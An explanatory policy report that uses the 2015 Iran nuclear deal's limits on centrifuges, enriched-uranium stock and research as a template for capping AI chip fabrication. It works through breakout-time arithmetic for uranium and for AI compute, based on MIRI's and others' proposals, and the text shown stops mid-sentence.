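# The 2015 Iran nuclear deal's centrifuge, stockpile and research limits as a template for capping AI chip fabrication

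## What did the Iran deal limit, and who proposes limits on chip fabrication?

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran deal, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on the centrifuges it used to enrich uranium, its stockpile of enriched uranium and its research on better centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The limits slowed production enough that Iran would have needed about a year to make the material for one weapon, which would have given other governments time to respond.

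Developers train the strongest AI systems on very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a handful of factories make. Two groups of researchers who worry about advanced AI have proposed limiting computing power by capping production of these chips, though neither has worked out in detail how a cap would operate. The Iran deal is an example of how to cap an industry with both civilian and dangerous uses, with rules as specific as the number of machines allowed in a single hall.

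### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. The usual method, described in *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (US Department of Energy, Office of Nuclear Energy, 2025), is to feed uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) into a centrifuge and spin it at high speed. Uranium-238 is about one percent heavier, so it drifts toward the wall, and two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants pipe many of them together into a cascade, which enriches it in steps. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. Iran's first model, the IR-1, is also its weakest; the IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6 and IR-8 are later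 designs.

Nearly all commercial reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Weapons typically use about 90%, according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, a briefing from the US Congress's research arm (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The same centrifuges can make both, and reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to about 26 at 3.67%, the level the Iran deal allowed, and to about one-ninth at 90%. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already removed about four-fifths of the uranium-238 it would need to remove to make a bomb, so a limit on centrifuges alone would not have been enough.

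### The limits and their history

Most of the limits are in *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes. The rule on purchases is in the main text, which the Iran Primer reproduced as *The Final Deal* (2015). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked compliance, and a Joint Commission of all the parties decided on exceptions. Durations run from January 2016 unless the table gives another date.

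| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in at most 30 cascades; surplus machines in monitored storage, for use only as spares | 10 years; monitoring of storage, 15 |
| Machines at Fordow, an underground plant | 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, none of them enriching uranium | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years |
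| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Research | Uranium tests only on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers and with no build-up of enriched uranium; prototypes of new types only with Joint Commission approval | 10 years |
| Manufacturing | No new IR-1s unless the stock of spares fell to 500; up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year from the end of year 8, without rotors until after year 10 | In stages |
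| Sites | All enrichment at Natanz | 15 years |
| Purchases | Sensitive nuclear-related goods only through a procurement channel, with UN Security Council approval | 10 years from October 2015 |
| Supply chain | IAEA surveillance of uranium ore concentrate and of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 25 years for ore; 20 for parts |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016) reports in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total. EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*, the EU's official history, gives a cut of about 75% in enrichment capacity. The two figures are compatible because 6,104 machines stayed in place but only 5,060 of them could enrich uranium. The two organizations disagree about the uranium stockpile, which the Center says fell by 98% and EEAS says fell by about 90%.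 EEAS credits the deal with lengthening Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to get enough material for one bomb after deciding to break the limits.

The limits took effect on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the steps the deal required. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding a growing number of limits. Iran stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and that September France, Germany and the United Kingdom brought back UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" procedure. The Congressional Research Service judges that the deal is effectively no longer in force (*Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). In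 November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

### From silicon wafer to AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built to train and run AI models. It is made on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. The industry measures the capacity of a fab (a chip factory) in wafer starts per month. A lithography tool projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit thin films and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, while measuring tools detect defects. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer over a period of months.

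Lithography determines how fine the pattern on a chip can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, and can print in one pass patterns that DUV tools need several passes to print. Companies sell each generation of manufacturing technology as a "process node", with names like "3 nanometer" that no longer correspond to any one dimension on the chip. Each new node generally fits more transistors into the same area of silicon, which is what matters for a cap.

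To work as an accelerator, a processor needs a very fast supply of data, which comes from vertical stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins the stacks and the processor on a common base. The product then goes through more testing before it goes into a server.

Very few firms can do any of this at the leading edge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names one maker of EUV machines, ASML of the Netherlands, and three makers of HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and has no rival of comparable scale or yield in packaging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors for AI chips at around 90% in 2025. Most AI chips that year were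 made with versions of its five-nanometer process, probably at only two or three plants.

The supply chain is not fully concentrated, though. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. ASML has a monopoly only on EUV tools, since Nikon and Canon also sell DUV tools. A cap that counted only EUV machines would therefore miss any AI chip made with DUV alone.

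### Who proposes a cap

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building such a system until it can be done safely. It would prohibit the largest training runs and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. This would fail if new chips could go untracked, so under Article VI monitors would follow AI chips from the fabrication of processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data center. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

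One paragraph of that article covers the cap. The coalition's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Such limits should leave room to replace aging chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The draft doesn't specify a number or a method for setting one. The Council decides by consensus, so there is no cap unless both countries agree to one.

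Another problem is that Scher and colleagues want to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity, which a country could use for a quick breakout after leaving the agreement, but they propose a limit on output. A fab running at a third of its capacity would comply, and its government could use the other two-thirds after withdrawing. The Iran deal limited installed centrifuges and sent the surplus into storage. The closest provision in the MIRI draft is a separate trade rule that would require the Council's consensus for any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between members.

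Scher and colleagues also consider a complete ban on new AI chips, as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They see a clear advantage in destroying existing chips as well, because a violator would then have to build up chip production first, which is slow and hard to hide. They still prefer to let production continue, because they think tracking is feasible and the permitted uses of AI are valuable. A ban would still require inspections to confirm that fabs were making only other kinds of chip.

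*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the other proposal, would cap chip production through quotas and licenses, so that large training runs could be halted by restricting the hardware they need. Countries or blocs would agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers, which would need a license to produce above a set volume. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the entries with factory output and shipping data. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its license or its access to lithography tools. The paper lists the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of quota holders, but not China, which is central to the MIRI draft.

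Al Ramiah and colleagues use as models the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual production quotas for controlled substances and the output targets of the oil producers' group OPEC. The drug quotas seem better designed, since the agency starts from an estimate of legitimate need and has legal power over the companies it regulates. But an agreement among chip-producing states would be more like OPEC, with governments bargaining over their own shares, and OPEC's members have often pumped more than they agreed to. Here too, there are no figures for how many chips the quotas should allow.

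Few people propose production caps, even among those who want international control of AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found caps only in these two, while six include some tracking of chip production. Koopmanschap also co-wrote one of the two. Both caps come from researchers and campaigners, not governments, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals on computing power in general as conceptual or in early negotiation. The United States controls exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Dutch and US restrictions cover ASML's EUV sales to China. These rules affect who gets the chips and equipment but don't limit how many chips the world makes.

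### What would correspond to what

For the Iran deal to serve as a template, each thing it limited needs a counterpart in chip production. The centrifuge could correspond to the lithography tool, separative work to wafer output, the uranium stock to the stock of AI chips, and the advanced centrifuge to the next process node. These pairings are an analogy, and neither proposal builds on them. The deal's negotiators did not intend it as a template, and wrote in the main text that its provisions should set no precedent for any other state.

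Lithography tools, like centrifuges, are countable, hard to make and indispensable. EUV tools should be easier to count, because Iran built its own centrifuges, whereas every EUV machine comes from ASML. But a lithography tool that prints AI processors can also print phone processors, while Iran's enrichment halls had one main product. A cap on tools would therefore affect much more than AI, unless it came with some way to reserve capacity for other chips.

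Negotiators can use separative work to add up the capacity of different centrifuges, because a unit represents the same amount of enrichment work whichever machine does it. Wafer starts are a cruder measure. A wafer of AI processors made on a new node can hold far more computing power than one made on an old node, and a wafer of phone chips holds almost none that is useful for training large models. For finished chips, Scher and colleagues use the "H100-equivalent", the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A limit on fabs would require converting wafers into a similar unit.

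The stockpile analogy is the weakest. A violator would have to enrich 3.67% uranium further before using it in a weapon, but could use an AI chip as soon as it was installed. Chips also have a working life of only a few years, while enriched uranium can be stored much longer. The starting inventory of chips is also much less certain. IAEA inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran declared. For chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner.

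Better technology defeats a limit based only on the number of machines, in both uranium enrichment and chipmaking. The 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz were all IR-1s, and the same number of a later model would have enriched uranium much faster. A fab that moves to the next node likewise gets more computing power out of each wafer. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would therefore restrict research on fabricating AI-relevant chips and on designing more efficient ones, with a technical body deciding which work to prohibit and which only to monitor. The Iran deal was far more specific. It specified centrifuge models, numbers of machines and test sites, and left computer modeling unrestricted until Iran wanted to build a prototype. Such lines would be harder to draw in chipmaking, because companies develop a new process on the same kinds of tools they later use for mass production.

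## How did the deal turn a one-year warning into limits on centrifuges and uranium?

The American negotiators wanted a year's warning and worked back from that to a number of centrifuges. Some of the year would pass before anyone acted. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, expected it to take several months to establish that Iran had broken the deal. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to reach that judgment, and political leaders would have to accept it and convince other governments. Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, thinks a year would have been enough for a diplomatic response and that three months probably would not. The figure was lower at first. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser, wrote of a minimum of 6 to 12 months, according to Common Dreams'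 *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014).

Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a country has, how highly enriched it is, how many centrifuges the country can run and how efficient they are. JINSA (2022), a US security think tank, notes that the deal restricted all four. Experts at the US national laboratories tested the negotiators' proposals, according to a US statement that the Iran Primer reproduced. Three equations and some round numbers come close to the answer from their elaborate modeling.

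### Separative work

Let $F$, $P$ and $T$ be the masses of the uranium entering a plant (the feed), the richer stream leaving it (the product) and the poorer one (the tails), and let $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_T$ be their uranium-235 fractions. No uranium disappears, and no uranium-235 does either, so

$$F = P + T \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_F F = x_P P + x_T T.$$

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

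$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_T}{x_F - x_T}.$$

Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from 3.67% feed, with 1.5% tails, takes about 40 kg of feed (0.885 / 0.0217). The 25 kg needed for a bomb therefore takes about 1,000 kg of feed.

To measure the effort, engineers give each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on its enrichment:

$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1 - x}.$$

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either one. Separative work is the value a plant adds by splitting one stream into two:

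$$S = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F).$$

In the same example, $V$ is 1.76 for the product, 4.06 for the tails and 3.03 for the feed. Each kilogram of product uses 40.8 kg of feed and leaves about 39.8 kg of tails, so it takes about 40 SWU. The 25 kg takes about 1,000 SWU.

The example comes from *Coming Up Short*, an unsigned post in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, evidently by the physicist Matthew Sharp. Sharp was the National Security Council's director for Iran nuclear issues in 2021–22, according to MIT's announcement of his appointment (2026). The post also works through the earlier step, from natural uranium to 3.67%, which takes about 8.5 kg of feed and 4.7 SWU per kilogram of product. It gives the tails for this step as "0.003%", but the results match tails of 0.3%, which is 0.003 written as a fraction. Tails of 0.003% would require about 21 SWU per kilogram.

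Making 1,000 kg of reactor-grade uranium feed takes 4,700 separative work units (SWU), and enriching it into enough 90% uranium for a bomb takes only 1,000 more SWU.

### A breakout, month by month

Sharp assumes that Iran starts with 300 kg of 3.67% uranium and 5,000 SWU a year, about one SWU for each centrifuge at Natanz. Every month it installs two more cascades of 170 IR-1s, which start running the following month. It can use one-twelfth of its annual capacity each month, and every 4.7 SWU produces another kilogram of feed.

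| Month | Capacity (SWU a year) | 3.67% uranium made (kg) | Total at month's end (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 89 | 389 |
| 2 | 5,340 | 95 | 483 |
| 3 | 5,680 | 101 | 584 |
| 4 | 6,020 | 107 | 691 |
| 5 | 6,360 | 113 | 804 |
| 6 | 6,700 | 119 | 922 |
| 7 | 7,040 | 125 | 1,047 |

Iran passes 1,000 kg in the seventh month. If it can switch all its cascades to the new task at once, the last 1,000 SWU take just under two more months, for a total of about nine months. In practice the switch would take time, which brings the total closer to a year. Sharp admits to "some hand-waving" here. Iran might also stop at 20% on the way, which would use less feed but take longer.

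Two of Sharp's simplifications make the estimate too short. The deal's 300 kg limit is the weight of UF6, which is only about two-thirds uranium, so the stock contains about 203 kg of uranium. The IAEA's "significant quantity", the standard measure of a bomb's worth, is 25 kg of uranium-235. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, converts this to about 28 kg of 90%-enriched uranium metal. With both corrections, the same arithmetic gives about ten months, not counting any time for reconfiguration.

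### Trading one limit against another

In this model it doesn't matter which step a centrifuge is working on, so the work for each step of the breakout can be added together. Iran needs 3,290 SWU to produce the 700 kg of feed it lacks and 1,000 SWU for the final step, a total of 4,290 SWU. Without Sharp's rounding to whole months, that takes 8.3 months. The other results below come from changing one number in his model at a time.

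| Assumption changed | Months to a bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| No uranium in stock | 10.4 |
| 1,000 kg in stock | 2.3 |
| Starting capacity of 2,500 SWU a year | 11.8 |
| Starting capacity of 10,000 SWU a year | 4.8 |
| No new cascades | 10.3 |
| Six new cascades a month | 6.6 |
| 20 kg of 90% uranium is enough | 6.4 |
| 12.5 kg of 90% uranium is enough | 3.2 |

A larger uranium stockpile would have undone the limit on centrifuges. Every 100 kg saves Iran 470 SWU, more than a month's work for the whole permitted plant. Had Iran kept 1,000 kg, the same 5,000 centrifuges would have needed just over two months to break out. The Washington Institute found the same effect for a larger plant with 9,000 IR-1s, where it estimated that breakout would take six to seven months from natural uranium and three months from 3.5% uranium.

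Negotiators could therefore allow Iran more centrifuges if it kept less uranium, or the reverse. Pre-deal media reports cited by the Washington Institute said Iran would keep around 6,500 operating centrifuges. In Sharp's model, 6,500 centrifuges give the same breakout time as 5,000 only if the uranium stock falls from 300 kg to about 80 kg. Removing the stock altogether adds almost exactly as much breakout time as preventing Iran from installing any new cascades.

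If the uranium stockpile stays fixed, breakout time is roughly inversely proportional to enrichment capacity. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* started from the official breakout time of 12 months and calculated that a four-week breakout would require 13 times the capacity.

### Why 5,060 machines, 300 kg and 3.67%

Heinonen and Henderson estimate that producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium, takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would therefore need a year. By their account, Washington rated the IR-1 centrifuge at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, so to keep a one-year warning it could allow Iran at most about 5,000 of them.

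The limit was 5,060 centrifuges rather than 5,000, probably because of how Iran had grouped its machines. It built its IR-1 cascades with 164 or 174 machines each, and sixteen of the smaller size plus fourteen of the larger make 30 cascades with 5,060 machines. Paragraph 27 of the annex, in the text published by EEAS, also required Iran to leave the cascades "in their current configurations". This mattered because, as *Uranium* explains, the Natanz cascades were not set up to make highly enriched uranium efficiently. To make it, Iran would have had to rearrange them or accept slower production.

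A limit on the number of centrifuges leaves a gap if each centrifuge can be made to enrich more uranium. For that reason, Heinonen and Henderson wanted the deal to limit total capacity to 5,000 SWU a year. The final text limits "enrichment capacity" but expresses the limit as a number of IR-1 centrifuges. Paragraph 55 partly closes the gap by requiring an agreed procedure for measuring how well the centrifuges perform. According to *Uranium*, a significant improvement in the IR-1 would then have counted as exceeding the limit.

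The 300 kg limit kept Iran well short of the feed needed for one bomb. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, the limit was calculated to produce a one-year breakout. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* (2015), put the permitted stock at a fifth of a bomb's worth. That agrees with the corrected figures above, which put the stock at 203 kg of uranium and the feed for a bomb at about 1,100 kg.

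A limit on weight would have meant little without one on enrichment. If Iran had held its uranium at 20%, about 120 kg would have been enough for a bomb, and the permitted centrifuges could have enriched it to weapons grade in less than a month. The 3.67% ceiling still allowed Iran to make power-reactor fuel. Paragraph 9 sets the same maximum for fuel in the redesigned research reactor at Arak. The annex does not explain why the parties chose 3.67% rather than, say, 3.5% or 4%, but a small difference either way would hardly have changed the breakout time.

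### Getting down to 300 kg

Iran had nearly 12 tons of low-enriched uranium in various chemical forms, according to *Uranium*, far more than the deal allowed. The Wisconsin Project estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* that this was enough for about seven warheads after further enrichment. Paragraph 57 let Iran dispose of the excess by diluting it back to its natural level or by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium.

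Before the deal, dilution seemed the more likely way to reduce the stockpile, since Iran claimed to have ruled out sending uranium abroad. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* (2015) estimated that dilution could deal with around 70% of the stock. Iran instead exported most of the material. In December 2015, US Secretary of State John Kerry announced that a ship had left for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 metric tons) of low-enriched uranium material. A cut from nearly 12 tons to 300 kg is about 97.5%, which supports the Center for Arms Control's figure of 98% over EEAS's 90%.

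Uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% had a separate rule because it needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Under paragraph 58, Iran had to make its uranium oxide in this range into fuel plates for its Tehran research reactor, transfer it abroad or dilute it to 3.67% or less. For 15 years Iran could not build or operate a plant to turn the plates back into gas. If it could not buy fuel for the reactor, the other parties would supply uranium enriched to 19.75% in lots of about 5 kg. They would send each new lot only after the IAEA had verified that the previous one was being made into fuel.

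Some finished reactor fuel did not count toward the 300 kg limit. Paragraph 59 exempted Russian fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors, and other foreign-made fuel that met international standards. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a technical working group agreed that Iran could not readily convert it back to UF6. The negotiators had not settled how to judge this, so they gave the group a year to develop criteria. Hinderstein (2025), in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks*, defends leaving the question open because it was too technical to hold up an agreement and the United States had a veto over the answer. But the strictness of a stock limit with exemptions depends on what is ruled exempt. The Belfer Center brief objected that Iran still had more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and that breakout time would fall if the excess grew.

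### Was one year the right estimate?

Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas agreed that the official assumptions implied a one-year warning, but thought they were far too optimistic. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* (2015), he cut the estimate to three months. Iran could make a bomb with 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which halved the time to six months. Turning a sixth of its near-20% uranium back into gas would cut another two months, and reinstalling its 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges would cut one more.

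Breakout time depends even more on the size of the bomb than Kuperman allowed. In Sharp's model, halving the uranium needed cuts the time from 8.3 months to 3.2, because the 300 kg stock then covers more than half the feed. But Iran might not have risked a smaller bomb. Allison and Samore, whose article Kuperman was answering, replied that a first bomb would probably need more material than an expert's design, and Brookings thought Iran would want certainty after gambling so much on a breakout. That is a reasonable guess about Iranian caution, but there is no physical requirement that a first bomb use the larger amount.

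Kuperman's argument about the 20% uranium was weaker. He wrote a week before the parties finished the deal, when Iran still insisted on keeping that material. Paragraph 58 of the final deal required Iran to turn it into fuel plates or get rid of it, much as Allison and Samore had predicted.

The two sides also disagreed about how fast Iran could bring back its stored machines. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that Kerry's calculation assumed no additional centrifuges for a year. Brookings disputed this, describing installation time as a significant part of the administration's estimate. It pointed out that Iran, at its fastest, had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next. That is at most three cascades a month, and in Sharp's model the third cascade saves Iran only about two weeks. The Belfer Center brief found it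 plausible that Iran could reinstall everything in 45 days, as Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, had warned.

The stored IR-2ms were a bigger weakness. Heinonen and Henderson rated each at 3 to 5 SWU a year. If Iran had restored all 1,000 in two months, as Kuperman supposed, and they had performed at the top of that range, the model's estimate would have fallen from 8.3 months to 5.7. Allison and Samore replied that the IAEA would notice as soon as Iran broke the seals. Kuperman answered that he was describing an open dash for a bomb, in which Iran would already have expelled the inspectors. Both points are fair, since early detection would give warning near the start of the dash but would not slow Iran's enrichment.

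Estimates also differed because nobody outside Iran knew exactly how well the IR-1 worked. Iran used 0.66 SWU a year per machine. Heinonen and Henderson read a remark by Salehi as implying 1.3, which they thought would shorten breakout to seven or eight months. In Sharp's model, the lower figure gives 11.5 months and the higher one 6.6. Brookings defended one SWU as the average over eight years of operation. It argued that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and so had little reason to hold its machines back.

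### What breakout time leaves out

All these estimates concern declared plants. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret plants. Iran had already built Fordow in secret. Limiting Natanz to 5,060 centrifuges could not stop Iran from building a hidden plant elsewhere, so the deal relied on inspections and the monitoring of ore and centrifuge parts to guard against one. In the deal's defense, the association says the negotiators wanted to make breakout slow and unattractive while inspectors watched for secret plants, and never expected to make it impossible.

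Breakout time covers only the production of enough material for a bomb, not the building of one. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the core and assemble a device that a missile could carry. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), report former US officials' view that this could take about a year. They also cite a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that Iran was six months from enough material but two years from a bomb. People who confuse the two periods will think the danger more immediate than it is. But the later steps are easier to hide, so uranium production remains the best stage at which to catch a violation. Levite wanted inspectors to monitor weapons work too, and noted that the parties had never implemented the section of the deal that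 banned it.

The usual definition also assumes that Iran would take this risk for a single, untested bomb, which Davenport and Masterson consider highly unlikely. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* instead assumes an arsenal of at least five warheads, Iran's original goal. In Sharp's model, Iran would have needed more than two and a half years under the deal's limits to enrich enough uranium for five bombs, so the one-year figure was cautious by that standard.

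Another objection is that breakout time measures a country's capability, not its intent. From 2019 to mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, but Davenport and Masterson saw no sign that its leaders were closer to deciding to build a bomb. They wanted technical limits alongside a political strategy that would give Iran less reason to build one. Brookings accepted that breakout time was an oversimplification but valued it because it gave negotiators a number for comparing possible deals.

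That comparison does not depend on a precise forecast. Even specialists gave wide ranges. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put Iran's breakout time in February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Iran's own planners were uncertain too because, as *Uranium* points out, Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium and could not be sure of finishing on schedule before other governments responded.

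## What would a one-year warning mean for AI chip production?

Neither proposal for a production cap includes a breakout calculation for chips. The equivalent of Iran's one-year warning would be the time a violator needs to gather a specified amount of computing power outside anyone else's control. That time depends on how much computing power counts as dangerous, how much the violator already has and how fast it can make more.

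### A breakout formula for chips

Let $C$ be the threshold, $U$ the uncontrolled stock of chips at the moment of the breach, and $p(t)$ the monthly production available to the violator from then on, all in H100-equivalents. Breakout time $T$ is the earliest time at which

$$U + \int_0^T p(t)\,dt \;\ge\; C.$$

If production is steady, this becomes

$$T = \max\left(0,\ \frac{C - U}{p}\right).$$

No source proposes this formula; it is this report's own analogy with the uranium calculation. Like the uranium estimates, it covers only the time needed to produce the material, which here means chips. A violator would still have to install them and train a model.

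Production means the fabs' full capacity after the breach, even if the agreement had allowed less output. The stock means every chip the violator could use. In a secret breach, those are the chips that inspectors don't know about. In an open breach, the government could also expel the inspectors and take over the monitored chips on its territory. Iran's declared 300 kg of enriched uranium counted toward its breakout for the same reason.

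### How many chips there are

The count of 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten took from Epoch AI measures computing power, not the number of physical chips. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the figure in H100-equivalents, as of 31 March 2026. Epoch converts each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch, Nvidia had shipped about 4 million physical chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China.

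Of the 20.2 million, 4.5 million have no named owner. About 1.12 million of those belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixed category of smaller companies and unknown owners. A chip isn't hidden just because a public dataset doesn't name its owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

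Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out unsold inventory and chips smuggled into China, so the uncontrolled stock is larger than its count suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centers that Epoch has located held about 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to its methodology. That is well above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July, but the location of about half the stock is still unknown.

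The stock also tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to around 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. In the last quarter of 2025, cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures for each maker in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million for that quarter, or 1.5 million a month.

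### Two worked cases

We can use 1.74 million H100-equivalents as the threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives this as the median estimate of what OpenAI, the largest user among leading developers, was using at the end of 2025. This amount is enough to run one of the world's leading AI companies, including its service to about a billion users, but nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

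In the first case, governments have found and secured all but a million H100-equivalents. The violator needs another 0.74 million, which the world's fabs could make in two weeks at the late-2025 rate. To make that take a year, governments would have to limit capacity to 62,000 a month, about 4% of that rate.

In the second case, governments control only the chips with named owners. The remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents are already more than two and a half times the threshold, so breakout time is zero. Closing every fab in the world would not change that. Governments would have to monitor or remove about 2.8 million of them before a cap on fabs could provide any warning.

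The table adds a higher threshold of 5 million, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025.

| Threshold | Uncontrolled stock | Warning at late-2025 production | Capacity that gives a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 million | 4.5 million | None | No cap is low enough |
| 1.74 million | 1 million | 2 weeks | 62,000 a month (4% of late-2025 rate) |
| 1.74 million | 0 | 5 weeks | 145,000 a month (10%) |
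| 5 million | 4.5 million | 10 days | 42,000 a month (3%) |
| 5 million | 1 million | 2.7 months | 333,000 a month (22%) |
| 5 million | 0 | 3.3 months | 417,000 a month (28%) |

Controlling every existing chip would not be enough either, because fabs working at the late-2025 rate would need only five weeks to produce as much computing power as OpenAI has.

These caps are hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which calls for production to leave room for replacing old chips. Epoch thinks an AI chip probably lasts three to six years. Keeping 20.2 million H100-equivalents running would therefore take 280,000 to 560,000 new ones a month, at least four times the cap in the first case. With that much capacity, the warning would fall from a year to between six weeks and just under three months. Governments that want a year's warning at this threshold would have to let the world's stock of AI chips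 shrink.

All of this assumes that one violator gets the whole uncontrolled stock and the output of every fab, but a single country would get much less. China has 1.12 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei shipped another 132,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, with no cap, China would need about 14 months to reach the threshold. Another 100,000 smuggled chips would shorten that by roughly two months. The United States would need no time, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, about eight times the threshold.

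The American case also shows the limits of monitoring, because inspectors at a data center can raise the alarm when a government takes it over, but the government still has the chips. Iran's excess uranium went to Russia, where Iran could not get it back. The equivalent for chips would be to destroy them or move them to another country. Scher and colleagues think that if governments also decommissioned the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild it.

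### What a stock limit would have to count

A limit on chip stockpiles would need to be as broad as the 300 kg limit, which covered every chemical form of enriched uranium. It would start with finished accelerators, including those in warehouses and at server assemblers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tries to count chips once they are ready for installation, which can be months before they run in a data center.

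Next come unpackaged dies, the processors that a fab has finished but nobody has yet joined to memory. A violator with a packaging line could turn a store of these into accelerators much faster than it could make them from blank wafers. The same goes for stored high-bandwidth memory. Neither part is much use alone, so the number of accelerators a violator could assemble from $D$ dies and $M$ gigabytes of memory is

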